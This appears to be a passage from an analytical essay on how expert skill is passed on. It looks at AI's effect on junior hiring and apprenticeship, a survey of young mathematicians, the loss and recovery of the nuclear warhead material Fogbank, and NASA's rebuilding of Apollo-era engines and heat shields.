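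Whether the change is worth making depends on how much weight people give to the future. Ide shows that if they give it enough, the later losses from the second machine outweigh its early gains for society as a whole.

### When automation gives the best experts more novices

Ide also considers how the time saved by automation could make up for the lost training. In the example above, an expert who used to need four novices for a project now needs three. If automation frees enough of her time to run a third more projects, she will train as many novices as before. If she can run even more, the best practices will spread faster than before the automation.

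That condition is hard to meet. Suppose each task takes a fixed amount of the expert's time to supervise, and a machine's task takes two-thirds as much as a novice's. The second machine then frees enough time for only about 8 per cent more projects. Even if machines needed no supervision, she could run exactly a third more projects and would only break even. She comes out ahead only if supervision becomes disproportionately easier as teams get smaller, perhaps because she spends less time coordinating people.

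Ide considers two other ways in which automation could be harmless or even helpful. Some routine work gives novices no useful contact with the expert, so they learn no less when it is automated. And if automation leaves an expert with three novices instead of four, she may teach each of them better. The basic model leaves out both possibilities because it assumes that novices learn equally well from every task and that every novice learns everything.

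There is evidence that it matters whom people learn from, although most of it isn't about AI. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues that used office closures and later return-to-office orders at a large company. It found that young engineers who sat with more experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Oyer found that economists who finished their doctorates when universities were hiring little started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards. These findings support Ide's assumption that a worse first placement does lasting harm, but they don't show that AI is causing worse placements. The only evidence for that is anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

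Two other economists, Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, model a single expert training a single novice. In Ide's summary, the novice cannot commit to staying once she is trained, so the expert hands over knowledge gradually to keep her working. AI that does entry-level work reduces the value of her work to the expert during training, which could make training her no longer worthwhile. But if AI also makes expertise more valuable, the novice has more reason to stay until she is fully trained, and the arrangement may survive.

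In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues (2026), AI agents can replace people's own efforts to learn, and the knowledge that everyone shares then erodes. This can happen without any single apprenticeship breaking down. An employer would find this harder to notice than either of the other problems, because the loss would not appear in the employer's own records.

### Are there fewer junior jobs?

The models differ on whether automation does harm only if it reduces junior employment, but a large fall in it would be worrying in any of them. The Brookings commentary *Borrowed expertise* (2026) explains why firms might let this happen. A firm that uses AI for routine drafting and analysis saves money by hiring fewer juniors, and the resulting shortage of seniors won't appear for perhaps fifteen years. The firm may expect to recruit seniors from competitors then, but there will be nobody to recruit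 if the competitors have all done the same.

The best-known data are monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) follows these records up to September 2025 and reports a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations whose tasks AI can most readily do or assist with. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace people's work rather than assist with it, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

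*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* was revised in August 2026, with data up to June. On the revised version's measure, young workers in exposed occupations were 15 per cent behind those in less exposed ones in July 2025 and 19 per cent behind a year later, according to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. These figures are gaps between the two groups relative to their earlier trends, not shares of young workers who lost their jobs. The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer people. The researchers found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy.

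Other data also suggest reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Hosseini and Lichtinger, using records of 65 million workers at 280,000 firms, found that junior employment at firms adopting generative AI fell by 9 per cent relative to other firms, while senior employment was unaffected. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* in October 2026 that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Fewer contracts were also ending, so hiring may have fallen partly because there were fewer vacancies to fill.

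### Other explanations for the gap

A slump in the technology industry could produce a similar pattern, since the industry employs many young people in exposed jobs. A shift of remote work to other countries could do the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations in the 2025 version by leaving out technology firms and then jobs that people can do remotely, and the result held. They also allowed for shocks that affected a whole firm, such as a loss of customers.

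The 2026 revision gives more reasons for caution. It reports that the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and that some of it opened before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. Once the researchers allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the result depends more on how they set up the analysis. These findings seriously weaken a causal claim, though none of them makes the gap disappear.

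Short-term hiring figures may also mislead. In a model by Friebel and colleagues, AI changes the number of juniors that firms want for each senior. Firms freeze hiring while they adjust, and hiring then swings back and forth before it settles. If this is happening, a couple of bad years would be weak evidence of how many juniors firms will hire in the long run.

Unemployment figures look much less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined American survey data for June to August 2026. The unemployment rate of recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed did not change this conclusion. There was some sign of higher unemployment in occupations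 that allow remote work, so that rival explanation remains possible.

Both findings can be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop does not raise the unemployment rate, but she is not learning to program. Employment within the occupation is therefore a better measure of whether skill is passing to newcomers, though the evidence on it is less settled. Studies of other countries and datasets have found gains for young workers, or effects that vary by type of job, and a large Danish study found widespread use of chatbots but little effect on earnings.

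Even if AI caused the whole 19 per cent gap, the gap alone would not mean that a skill was dying out. In Henrich's equation, permanently shrinking a profession by 19 per cent changes average skill by $\beta \ln 0.81$, or about $-0.21\beta$, per generation. That could matter for a small craft near its threshold, but hardly for a profession with hundreds of thousands of members.

In Ide's model, the significance of the same figures depends on whether the missing jobs were with the best experts or with mediocre ones, and payroll studies of this kind have not yet shown where the displaced juniors went. Stanford and ADP now run a live dashboard of entry-level employment, described in *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The dashboard will show sooner than occasional papers whether the gap keeps growing, but it cannot show who is teaching whom, because it only counts jobs.

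### Young mathematicians reconsider

Mathematics is an early test of what newcomers do when AI becomes good at the work they are training for. In May 2026 an AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers run between 17 September and 8 October. The survey received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, about 85 per cent from graduate students.

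Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 69.9 per cent of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and 76.3 per cent expected more difficulty in getting an academic post.

Brandenberger and colleagues, who are graduate students, called the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90 to 85 per cent counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. Nearly all the answers came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further AI-generated solutions, so opinions may have changed since. The survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians are discouraged, but it can't be used to predict how many will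 leave.

The written comments are more informative about how skill passes to newcomers. One respondent's first paper began when an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations that AI could easily have done. The respondent got a research project and a mentor for the rest of the doctorate, and now urges senior mathematicians to keep giving students such projects. This closely resembles the exchange in Ide's model, in which doing routine work gives a newcomer access to someone more experienced.

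Another respondent used to enjoy sharing unfinished work but had become afraid to, in case somebody gave the problem to an AI and published first. If many people feel this way, learners will see less of how others work and have fewer people to copy, even if nobody leaves the field.

Several respondents said AI had affected their own learning. One who sometimes asked AI to explain a paper step by step found it harder each time to work through an argument unaided. A doctoral student who avoided AI to learn properly was competing for jobs against students who used it and had published more. Such competition gives newcomers an incentive to skip the practice that would make them experts.

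Others found AI helpful. One said they understood papers much faster because they no longer had to wait for a meeting with an adviser to get a question answered. Another said that AI had made unsolved problems less daunting, but admitted to missing obvious observations that weren't among AI's suggestions. Some expected mathematics to keep attracting people who want to understand it, as it did after calculators. These are all self-reports, and nobody tested whether the people who felt they were learning more or less were right.

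### Measuring transmission in one workplace

An employer can do better than a survey, because it can find out who works with whom. Henrich derived his model from the Price equation, a general formula for change in a population, and it also works as a way of keeping accounts. Average skill changes from one generation to the next by the sum of two amounts:

- the experts' average skill weighted by how many trainees each has, minus their ordinary average
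- the average difference between a trainee's final skill and that of her own expert

Suppose a department has four experts and eight trainees, and a new AI tool leads the best expert to take fewer trainees. The scores are invented and represent results on a test taken without AI.

| Expert's score | Trainees before the tool | Trainees after the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4 | 2 |
| 80 | 2 | 2 |
| 70 | 1 | 2 |
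| 60 | 1 | 2 |

The experts' ordinary average is 75. Before the tool, their average weighted by number of trainees was 81.25, which is 6.25 points higher because most trainees were with the better experts. If trainees finish 5 points below their own expert on average, the next generation will average 76.25, slightly better than the present one. After the tool arrives, the weighted average is only 75, the same as the ordinary average, and the next generation will average 70. The department still has the same experts and the same number of trainees, and judging by the 5-point gap, each trainee still learns as large a share of what her expert knows.

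The remedy depends on which of the two amounts has changed. If the first has fallen, trainees have moved to weaker teachers, and the employer can reserve places with the best teachers. If the second has worsened, trainees are learning less from the same teachers, possibly because the tool now does the work that would have taught them. Moving them to a better teacher would help less than giving them back some of that work.

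The employer should count the hours each trainee and expert work together, since a trainee may rarely see her official supervisor. It should also calculate the second amount separately for each expert, because the most skilled person is not always the best teacher. With eight trainees, one unusually strong or weak trainee can change the result, so a small department would have to combine several years' intake or share figures with similar departments. The employer also needs scores from before the tool arrived, and every year some of the trainees who could have provided them finish their training.

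## Rebuilding from incomplete records: the warhead material Fogbank

When no one is left to teach a skill, people who want it back have to rebuild it. The United States had to do this with Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. The government stopped making Fogbank in the early 1990s, found in 2000 that it needed more, and had no usable new material until 2008.

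Most of the public facts about Fogbank come from GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the unclassified summary of a secret audit for Congress. The material's composition is still secret, but its history is fairly well known.

### Closing the plant

Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1970s and 1980s. The government then ended production and dismantled the buildings, keeping only a pilot plant with a few machines that had made small quantities for tests.

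Nobody at the time planned to make more. But the end of nuclear testing in 1992 ended the practice of replacing old warheads with new designs, and in 1996 the government began a programme to make the old ones last another 20 to 30 years. In 2000 the programme began work on the W76, a submarine warhead that made up more than half of the country's deployed warheads, and the W76 needed new Fogbank.

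By then almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, had kept few records of the process.

At the start of the W76 programme, NNSA listed Fogbank among the highest risks. To reduce the risk, it planned to build a new plant early enough to relearn the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make.

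### How the three safeguards failed

NNSA estimated that its staff would need two years to test and perfect the process, so it wanted the new plant running by March 2005. The plant started about a year late. Its schedule had no margin for delay, even though Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility in 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and to calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied, and NNSA insisted late in the project on stricter ones, which required installing equipment that could withstand storms and earthquakes.

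The manager of the W76 programme could do little about this, because a different office was in charge of construction. The manager complained to headquarters as soon as the plant missed its March 2005 date, but headquarters did not resolve the problems.

The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003. NNSA then moved the money to other warhead programmes that it considered more urgent. It paid for more work in 2004, when it saw that the new plant might be late. Staff discovered that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product, and they adjusted the process. But they did less of this work than NNSA had planned.

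The substitute would have been cheaper and easier to make. NNSA considered it in 2000 but dropped it, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In a review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA itself warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. NNSA also had better reasons for dropping the substitute. Computer models at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead's nuclear components, were not yet good enough to show that the substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank. The Navy also strongly preferred Fogbank because it had worked in nuclear tests. NNSA did not return to the substitute until March 2007.

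Three safeguards should each have given NNSA a chance to avoid a delay, but they all needed money or attention years before any problem was visible. Because the agency was confident that it could make Fogbank, it had little reason to protect any of them.

### One year of practice, then another

In March 2007, when the new plant had been running for about a year, NNSA discovered that the final batches of Fogbank had problems. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and the factories. NNSA still missed the September 2007 deadline for the first refurbished warhead. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009), production succeeded in spring 2008. Los Alamos National Laboratory dates the first refurbished warhead to September 2008.

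| Step | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| New plant starts | March 2005 | About March 2006 |
| Staff can make good Fogbank | About March 2007 | Spring 2008 |
| First refurbished warhead | September 2007 | September 2008 |

Every step came about a year late, and staff needed roughly two years in the new plant to make good material, as NNSA had estimated. Going by these dates, NNSA estimated the relearning time well but lost half of it before the plant opened. GAO made much the same point, observing that the plant's delay almost exactly matched the programme's.

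However, the match is not reliable evidence, because staff spent the second of those years on an emergency footing, with help from across the weapons complex. At an ordinary pace, two years might not have been enough.

The September 2008 date refers to finishing the first refurbished warhead, not delivering it. In February 2009 NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished W76 into the stockpile. Three months later, a Navy spokesman said the Navy had received none, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported. NNSA explained that a federal council had accepted the design. It said Fogbank was by then no longer a problem, and the remaining question was about possible minor defects in the warhead's arming system.

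### An impurity that mattered

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explained the reason for the trouble. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes parts of it. With most of the original staff gone, a new team had reconstructed the process from historical records. They worked in a new plant that met modern health and safety requirements, and their Fogbank was purer than the old material.

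The new Fogbank was too pure. The old process had left in an impurity that the product depended on, and nobody had recorded this dependence because the original makers did not know about it. Cleaner modern methods removed the impurity, so NNSA had to change the process to make the new Fogbank as impure as the old.

Better record-keeping alone would therefore not have saved Fogbank. The original makers did not know the impurity's role, so they could not have written it in a manual or explained it in interviews before they retired, though experienced people might have found the fault sooner. Strictly speaking, this was not tacit knowledge, since nobody had it. Collins's study describes a similar case, in which laser builders succeeded because of a transformer property that everyone thought unimportant.

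People can also miss this kind of gap when they test the documents in practice. Suppose that in 1990 Y-12 had asked capable outsiders to make a batch in the old plant using its manual. They would probably have succeeded, because the old process would have left the impurity in, and Y-12 would have concluded that the manual was complete. The gap appears only when someone follows the manual with different equipment or ingredients, so a trial should deliberately change some of these.

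Samples might have helped more than a longer manual. A factory that closes could keep samples of each ingredient, the material at each stage, and the finished product. A later team could then compare its own material with the old at every step and see where the two first differed, even if nobody had known which difference would matter. Some samples would spoil with age, and some processes have too many stages for this to be practical.

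Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes an AI tool that lets its researchers search more than two million documents. The tool could speed up a reconstruction like this one, but it could not find a fact that nobody had written down.

The new team learned from its failure that the impurity matters, and can now control it deliberately. Their predecessors had got the impurity right by luck and could have lost it at any time, for example by changing a cleaning step. If that had happened while the old plant was still running, its staff would have noticed that new batches were worse than the previous month's and could have looked for what had changed. The new team had to find the difference after a gap of more than a decade, when nearly everything had changed.

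### What the overrun paid for

GAO reported an overrun of $69 million, including $23 million for a substitute for Fogbank. Many accounts mistakenly give the cost of recovering Fogbank as $92 million, which is the total if the $23 million is added again.

| Part of the overrun | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing the substitute | $23 million |
| Keeping the assembly plant on standby | $24 million |
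| Total | $69 million |

Confusion in the press may have encouraged the error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009) noted that the Washington Post had put the cost of the new plant at $23 million, the sum GAO gave for the substitute. Anyone who took that figure for a building cost would naturally have added it to the overrun.

Even the correct figure measures how far spending exceeded the plan, not what it cost to rebuild the skill. None of its three parts covers building the new plant, and only the $22 million went directly toward making Fogbank work. The substitute was a backup that NNSA never needed for the W76.

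The $24 million went to Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads. Pantex could not start work in September 2007 because NNSA had lost the skill of making Fogbank and the material was delayed. NNSA used part of the money to keep the plant's technicians in practice while they waited.

The overrun was only about 2.6 per cent of the $2.7 billion that NNSA estimated for the whole W76 programme in fiscal year 2006. The estimate had been $2.1 billion in 2004 and $6.2 billion in 2005, and it shifted as NNSA changed the number of warheads and its accounting rules. These changes make it hard to work out the total cost of rebuilding Fogbank, and so whether keeping the old plant would have been cheaper.

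The delay also forced the Navy to replace ageing parts in its old W76 warheads while it waited, and to postpone installing the refurbished ones from April 2008 to April 2009. NNSA planned to catch up by producing more warheads each year, but production officials warned that they might not manage this without extra resources, or if anything else went wrong.

### A plastic that NNSA did not have to remake

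The same audit describes a missing material that NNSA dealt with differently. When NNSA was refurbishing the B61 bomb, it assumed it could reuse an important plastic from the old bombs, but tests showed that the plastic did not work properly under certain conditions. NNSA no longer made the plastic, so it tried to develop a better one. This added $11 million to the cost, and the new material would not hold the shape the bomb needed.

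NNSA had been testing the bomb against requirements from the 1960s, including conditions in which the military no longer used it. Once the military dropped the outdated requirement, the old plastic was good enough, and NNSA took what it needed from other B61s that it was dismantling. A cut in the stockpile also reduced the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds.

The military took four years to change the requirement, and NNSA spent time and money on the new plastic in the meantime. Before rebuilding a lost capability, an organization would therefore do well to check whether anyone still needs it to the original standard and whether enough of the old product survives to reuse. Reuse only works for a while, because the supply of old bombs is limited. Developing a new material can also fail, as the B61 shows, so NNSA might have had trouble with a substitute for Fogbank too.

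### Lost knowledge or bad management

People who agreed on most of these facts drew opposite conclusions from them. GAO said that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material." Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the Los Angeles Times that he didn't know how "we forgot how to make fogbank", but that it had happened.

In a list of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank or forgotten how to make it. The agency said its difficulties were normal when starting to produce a complex material, but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made the job harder.

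The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blamed management. Its *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work* (2009) cited GAO's criticism of how NNSA had run the programme and warned against mistaking managerial incompetence for a loss of technical expertise. In August the Center more cautiously judged that bad planning had mattered at least as much as any shortage of trained staff or modern buildings. It was responding to the Washington Post's Walter Pincus, who had presented Fogbank as proof of both shortages.

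Everyone except the auditors had something at stake. NNSA needed Congress to trust it with the stockpile. Many arms control advocates feared that talk of lost expertise would become an excuse to resume nuclear testing. NukeWatch, a group that favours eventual disarmament, wrote in *Curating the Stockpile* that people had already used the loss of Fogbank to argue for building new warheads. These motives help explain why each side wanted a single cause, though they don't make any of the explanations wrong.

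NNSA's denial depends partly on what counts as knowing how to make Fogbank. The recipe survived in one sense, because the new team had historical records to work from. But after a year of following it they were still making faulty material, so they did not know how to make Fogbank in practice. Los Alamos itself described the knowledge as lost in the title of its article, "Lost Knowledge Regained."

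The denial is also less reassuring than NNSA presumably intended. If restarting production was about as hard as starting it for any complex new material, the old records and the earlier success saved NNSA little work. A government that closed such a plant would then have to expect to start almost from scratch, even if it had kept careful records.

The management explanation is more hopeful because it implies that an organisation can recover a lost process on time if it starts early, pays for practice and gives one person authority over the schedule. The dates support this, since staff would have had the second year they needed before the deadline if the plant had opened on time. NukeWatch went further and concluded that NNSA only had to give the work some emphasis. But that emphasis meant mobilising laboratories and factories across the country, and NNSA still missed the first deadline. A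 small company trying to revive an old process would not have comparable resources.

Management and expertise are also hard to separate here, because some of the bad management was probably due to lost expertise among managers, whom nobody had thought to count as experts. Y-12's managers were running their first construction project of this kind in 30 years, and GAO listed their lack of recent experience among the reasons to expect trouble. Building and starting up a plant under nuclear safety rules takes skill that Y-12 had had little chance to practise.

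The fairest reading is that lost knowledge made a period of relearning necessary and bad management made it end too late. GAO's explanation gives anyone planning to rebuild a skill a reason to allow time for relearning even when records exist. The arms control analysts' explanation gives them a reason to protect that time when the budget comes under pressure. Neither explanation supports the conclusion that the skill was beyond recovery. The old and new plants were about fifteen years apart, well short of the two generations in MacKenzie and Spinardi's uninvention argument.

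### Knowing that the new material works

NNSA maintains that the new Fogbank is "as good as, if not better than" the original and meets its design requirements. Outsiders cannot check this because the requirements are secret, and NNSA's own ability to check it is also limited. The Navy had wanted Fogbank rather than a substitute because Fogbank had worked in nuclear tests, but those tests used the old material. They are evidence for the new Fogbank only if it matches the old in every way that affects the explosion.

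NNSA could not test the finished product in a nuclear explosion, so it had to reproduce the old material closely, including a feature that its makers had never intended. This is why a small difference in purity could hold up the whole programme. Someone rebuilding a lost bread recipe, by contrast, can taste the loaf, and it does not have to match the original. Rebuilding is likely to be harder wherever people cannot safely test the result in use, because they have to copy more of the original without knowing which parts matter.

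NNSA delivered the last refurbished W76 in 2018, so the new Fogbank was good enough to finish the programme. But other materials may cause the same problem. In March 2020, Allison Bawden, a director at GAO, reminded Congress of the Fogbank delay, as TWZ reports. She warned that future warheads would need newly made explosives, including some that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

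## Rebuilding Apollo engines and heat shields

Many people believe that NASA lost or destroyed the plans for the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, and could not build another. Some of those who think NASA faked the landings also claim that the rocket never worked and that NASA destroyed the plans to hide this.

In 2000, NASA corrected the story that the Saturn V blueprints had been lost, according to Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost?* (2017). The blueprints are on microfilm at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. A federal archive near Atlanta holds about 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents, more than a 40-foot shipping container can hold. Rocketdyne, which made the rocket's main engines, kept dozens of volumes of its own.

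The myth is still partly true. *Thunder in a bottle*, in The Space Review, draws on a search of the records near Atlanta and visits to four other archives. Hundreds of thousands of pages survive, but with considerable gaps, and the search found nothing close to a complete set. There never was one, because much of the detailed documentation belonged to the contractors, who did not have to give it to NASA or keep it after their contracts ended.

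These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a factory needs design calculations, material specifications and assembly instructions as well as blueprints. NASA could have the blueprints on microfilm and still lack much of the rest.

### Why a full set of plans would not be enough

The forum thread *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans?* quotes Shawcross, an official in NASA's Office of Inspector General, as saying that the real problem was "the hundreds of thousands of parts that are simply not manufactured any more," rather than the plans. The contractors had also scrapped their tooling, including the frames that held fuel tanks ten metres across. Anyone who wanted to rebuild the rocket would first have to design and build the tools.

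Some of the knowledge was never written down. As The Space Review points out, the plans for a house do not explain how to hammer in a nail. In the late 1960s, Rocketdyne began a programme to preserve what its staff knew about the F-1, the engine that powered the Saturn V's first stage. The company compiled twenty volumes of documents and recorded interviews with the people who designed and built the engine, asking which parts were difficult to make and what tricks they had learned. These questions suggest that Rocketdyne thought its engine drawings left out some of this practical knowledge.

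Rocketdyne started early enough to tape interviews with people who still remembered the work, which NNSA (the nuclear weapons agency) failed to do for Fogbank. Even so, the interviews probably left out anything the workers did without noticing.

In 1992 Rocketdyne estimated that it would cost $315 million in 1991 dollars to start making the F-1A, an improved version of the F-1 engine, after about two decades without production. This included $100 million for four test engines and a spare, but apparently not the cost of reopening the special test stands. Developing the original engine had cost $1.77 billion in the same dollars, so on these figures a restart would have cost about 18 per cent as much. This was a much larger saving than Soviet physicists got from the stolen plans of the American bomb.

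The estimate depended partly on the availability of experienced people. Rocketdyne counted 248 current employees with F-1 experience and another 76 retirees who were available. It also had a precedent, having restarted production of a Delta rocket engine in 1989 after a 21-year gap. Fourteen years after the estimate, The Space Review warned that far fewer experienced people were left. Such an estimate therefore goes out of date as the workforce ages, even if the documents remain intact.

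The number of engines matters too. The Space Review converted the figures to 2005 dollars, which gave $445 million for the restart and $21 million for each engine in an order of at least 40. If $R$ is the restart cost, $c$ the cost of making one engine and $n$ the number ordered, each engine costs

$$\frac{R}{n} + c$$

That is about $32 million each for 40 engines. If only ten were built, the restart alone would add nearly $45 million to the price of each, and $c$ would probably be higher too. The F-1A also had to compete with the RS-68, which was already in production for another rocket.

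### Taking an old engine apart

NASA reconsidered the F-1 around 2012, when it wanted more powerful boosters for its new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) describes how a small team of young engineers at Marshall retrieved the F-1's drawings and data and studied an engine the centre had in storage. The F-1 had last flown before they were born. It burns kerosene, but NASA's younger engineers had worked mostly with hydrogen engines.

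3D Systems' *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F‑1 engine* reports that the engine's blueprints were incomplete and that NASA worried about reassembling it correctly. The engine had more than 400 major parts. The scanning team first recorded its outer shape to show where everything belonged, then took it apart and scanned each part separately. This is a supplier's account of its own product, so it may exaggerate the gaps in the blueprints.

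Aerojet Rocketdyne, the successor to Rocketdyne, did something similar with an F-1A turbopump, the pump that forces propellant into the engine. Crocker (2017) reports in *Update on Risk Reduction Activities for a Liquid Advanced Booster* that the company dismantled the pump, made a digital model of it as built and compared the model with the engineering drawings, but he does not list the differences. This is good evidence that engineers did not want to rely on the drawings alone, but it does not show how far the original workers had departed from them.

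The Marshall team then chose the gas generator, which burns propellant to drive the turbopump and was small enough to fire in their own test area. They removed one from the stored engine and another, in almost pristine condition, from a Smithsonian engine. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket* identifies the Smithsonian engine as F-6049, which NASA had meant to use on Apollo 11 but grounded after a fault in a test.

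*Resurrecting the F-1* (Gradl and Black, 2012) presented the scanning in August 2012, and the team test-fired a gas generator on 10 January 2013. In February and March, engineers working for Dynetics, which had proposed the new booster, ran ten more tests. The old hardware ran for 235 seconds in total and performed as it had in the Apollo era. Modern instruments also recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s.

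This was an impressive start, but a gas generator is a small part of the engine. It produced about 31,000 pounds of force, whereas a whole F-1 produced 1.5 million. The firings also mainly showed that Apollo's workers had made something durable, not that anyone could make another.

A later test came closer to showing that. Aerojet Rocketdyne 3D-printed a new injector, the part that sprays propellant into the gas generator, by melting metal powder with a laser. In September 2015 engineers fired it with an original valve and combustor on the same test stand, and the results closely matched those of the old injector. Crocker worked for Dynetics, which wanted to sell the booster to NASA, but the test compared an old part directly with a new one, so there is little reason to doubt the result.

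### Designing the handwork out

The engineers proposed a new version, the F-1B, rather than an exact copy. It would keep the parts of the old design that had worked well and replace those that were expensive to make.

Many of the expensive parts were handmade. Crocker describes the original combustion chamber, nozzle extension and exhaust manifold as "hand-crafted." The chamber's wall was assembled from tubes. For the F-1B, Aerojet Rocketdyne planned to machine the chamber's inner lining from a single block of metal and bond it to an outer jacket with heat and pressure. Printing the injector reduced the number of parts to make and join, and saved months of machining. But the printer was too small for the whole injector, so a welder still had to attach a separately made section.

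Crocker gives no total for the parts or welds the F-1B would have saved, but the RS-25, the Space Shuttle's main engine, suggests what was possible. Its makers cut the number of welds by 78 per cent when they redesigned one component, a beach-ball-sized device that damps pressure oscillations (L3Harris, 2024). More than 30 components of the new RS-25 use 3D printing.

NASA ran short of money for the booster research and gave the F-1B a lower priority. The team had drawn the major parts of the new combustion chamber but never built it, and it never fired the gas generator and turbopump together. The study showed that a fairly small team could understand an old engine from its drawings and surviving hardware and make a working replacement for at least one important part, but it did not establish that engineers could make a complete F-1 by either the old methods or the new ones.

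The RS-25 also suggests that a full production restart can be slow even when experts are still at work. Engineers had kept refurbishing these engines between Shuttle flights, so The Space Review doubted that restarting production would be a major expense. NASA ordered the restart in 2015, and L3Harris (2025) announced that the new engine had passed a 500-second acceptance test in 2025. The company had to restart supply chains and production lines across the country and find and approve new suppliers. It was also redesigning parts, so those ten years are not a measure of how long relearning takes.

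### An Apollo heat shield in a new form

NASA did bring one Apollo technology, the heat shield material Avcoat, back into use. It protected the Apollo capsules on their return to Earth and now protects Orion, the capsule of the Artemis Moon programme.

*Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026) explains how Avcoat, an epoxy resin containing silica fibres and tiny glass spheres, protects the capsule. As the capsule enters the atmosphere, the resin decomposes, leaving a charred outer layer that gradually wears away. The resin also releases gases that carry off much of the heat, similar to the way evaporating sweat cools the skin. These gases have to escape through the char.

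For Apollo, workers injected the Avcoat by hand into a honeycomb, one cell at a time. NASA used this method again for Orion's first test flight in 2014. For the next flight, Artemis I, it switched to 186 separately moulded blocks, which were easier to make and inspect.

Artemis I flew around the Moon without a crew in 2022. When it returned, engineers found more than 100 places where the heat shield's char had worn away differently than expected, according to the NASA Inspector General's report quoted in Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*. Some of the char had cracked and broken off. The capsule still landed on target, and officials said astronauts on board would have been fine.

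NASA took two years to explain the damage publicly. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* describes how investigators heated material with hot gas jets and lasers, ran wind tunnel and permeability tests, and sent pieces of the recovered shield to Marshall for examination. They concluded that the Avcoat had not been porous enough, so gas had become trapped inside it and the char had cracked and come away.

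The best evidence that the char loss depended on permeability came from the damaged shield. Its more permeable areas had been through the same flight but had not lost char in the same way. A comparison with Apollo would have been less convincing, because the capsules and their routes through the atmosphere were also different.

NASA kept the heat shield already made for Artemis II and changed the capsule's return path so that the shield would spend about 13 minutes at high temperature instead of 20. Similarly, the old plastic in the B61 bomb became good enough once the military dropped an outdated requirement. But NASA was relying on its explanation of the damage to keep four people safe.

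Artemis II returned on 10 April 2026 with its crew unharmed. In its first inspections, NASA found that much less char had been lost than on Artemis I, in line with its ground tests. In October NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. The full analysis found nine areas of lost material, compared with 103 on Artemis I, as Lausson (2026) also reported in *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*.

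Both shields were made of blocks that were less porous than NASA had expected, so the gentler return probably explains most of the improvement. This evidence comes from only one flight, however, and a shield that needs a particular return path gives mission planners less freedom. NASA is changing the design for later missions, according to *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*.

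### Did NASA forget how to make it?

There is only weak evidence that Artemis I was another Fogbank, in which a new generation copied an old material without understanding it. NASA had flown a honeycomb shield, filled by hand, only eight years earlier, so it had both the material and the old method available when it chose the blocks. It also had ordinary reasons for choosing them.

The old method more plausibly had a benefit that nobody had fully appreciated. The hand-filled honeycomb seems to have let gas escape more easily than the blocks did, much as Fogbank's old process had left in a necessary impurity. But this would be lost knowledge only if someone on Apollo had known how much permeability mattered and failed to pass it on. NASA's explanation of the damage does not require anyone to have forgotten anything. Engineers changed a design and did not foresee one of the consequences, which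 also happens when their predecessors are still available to consult.

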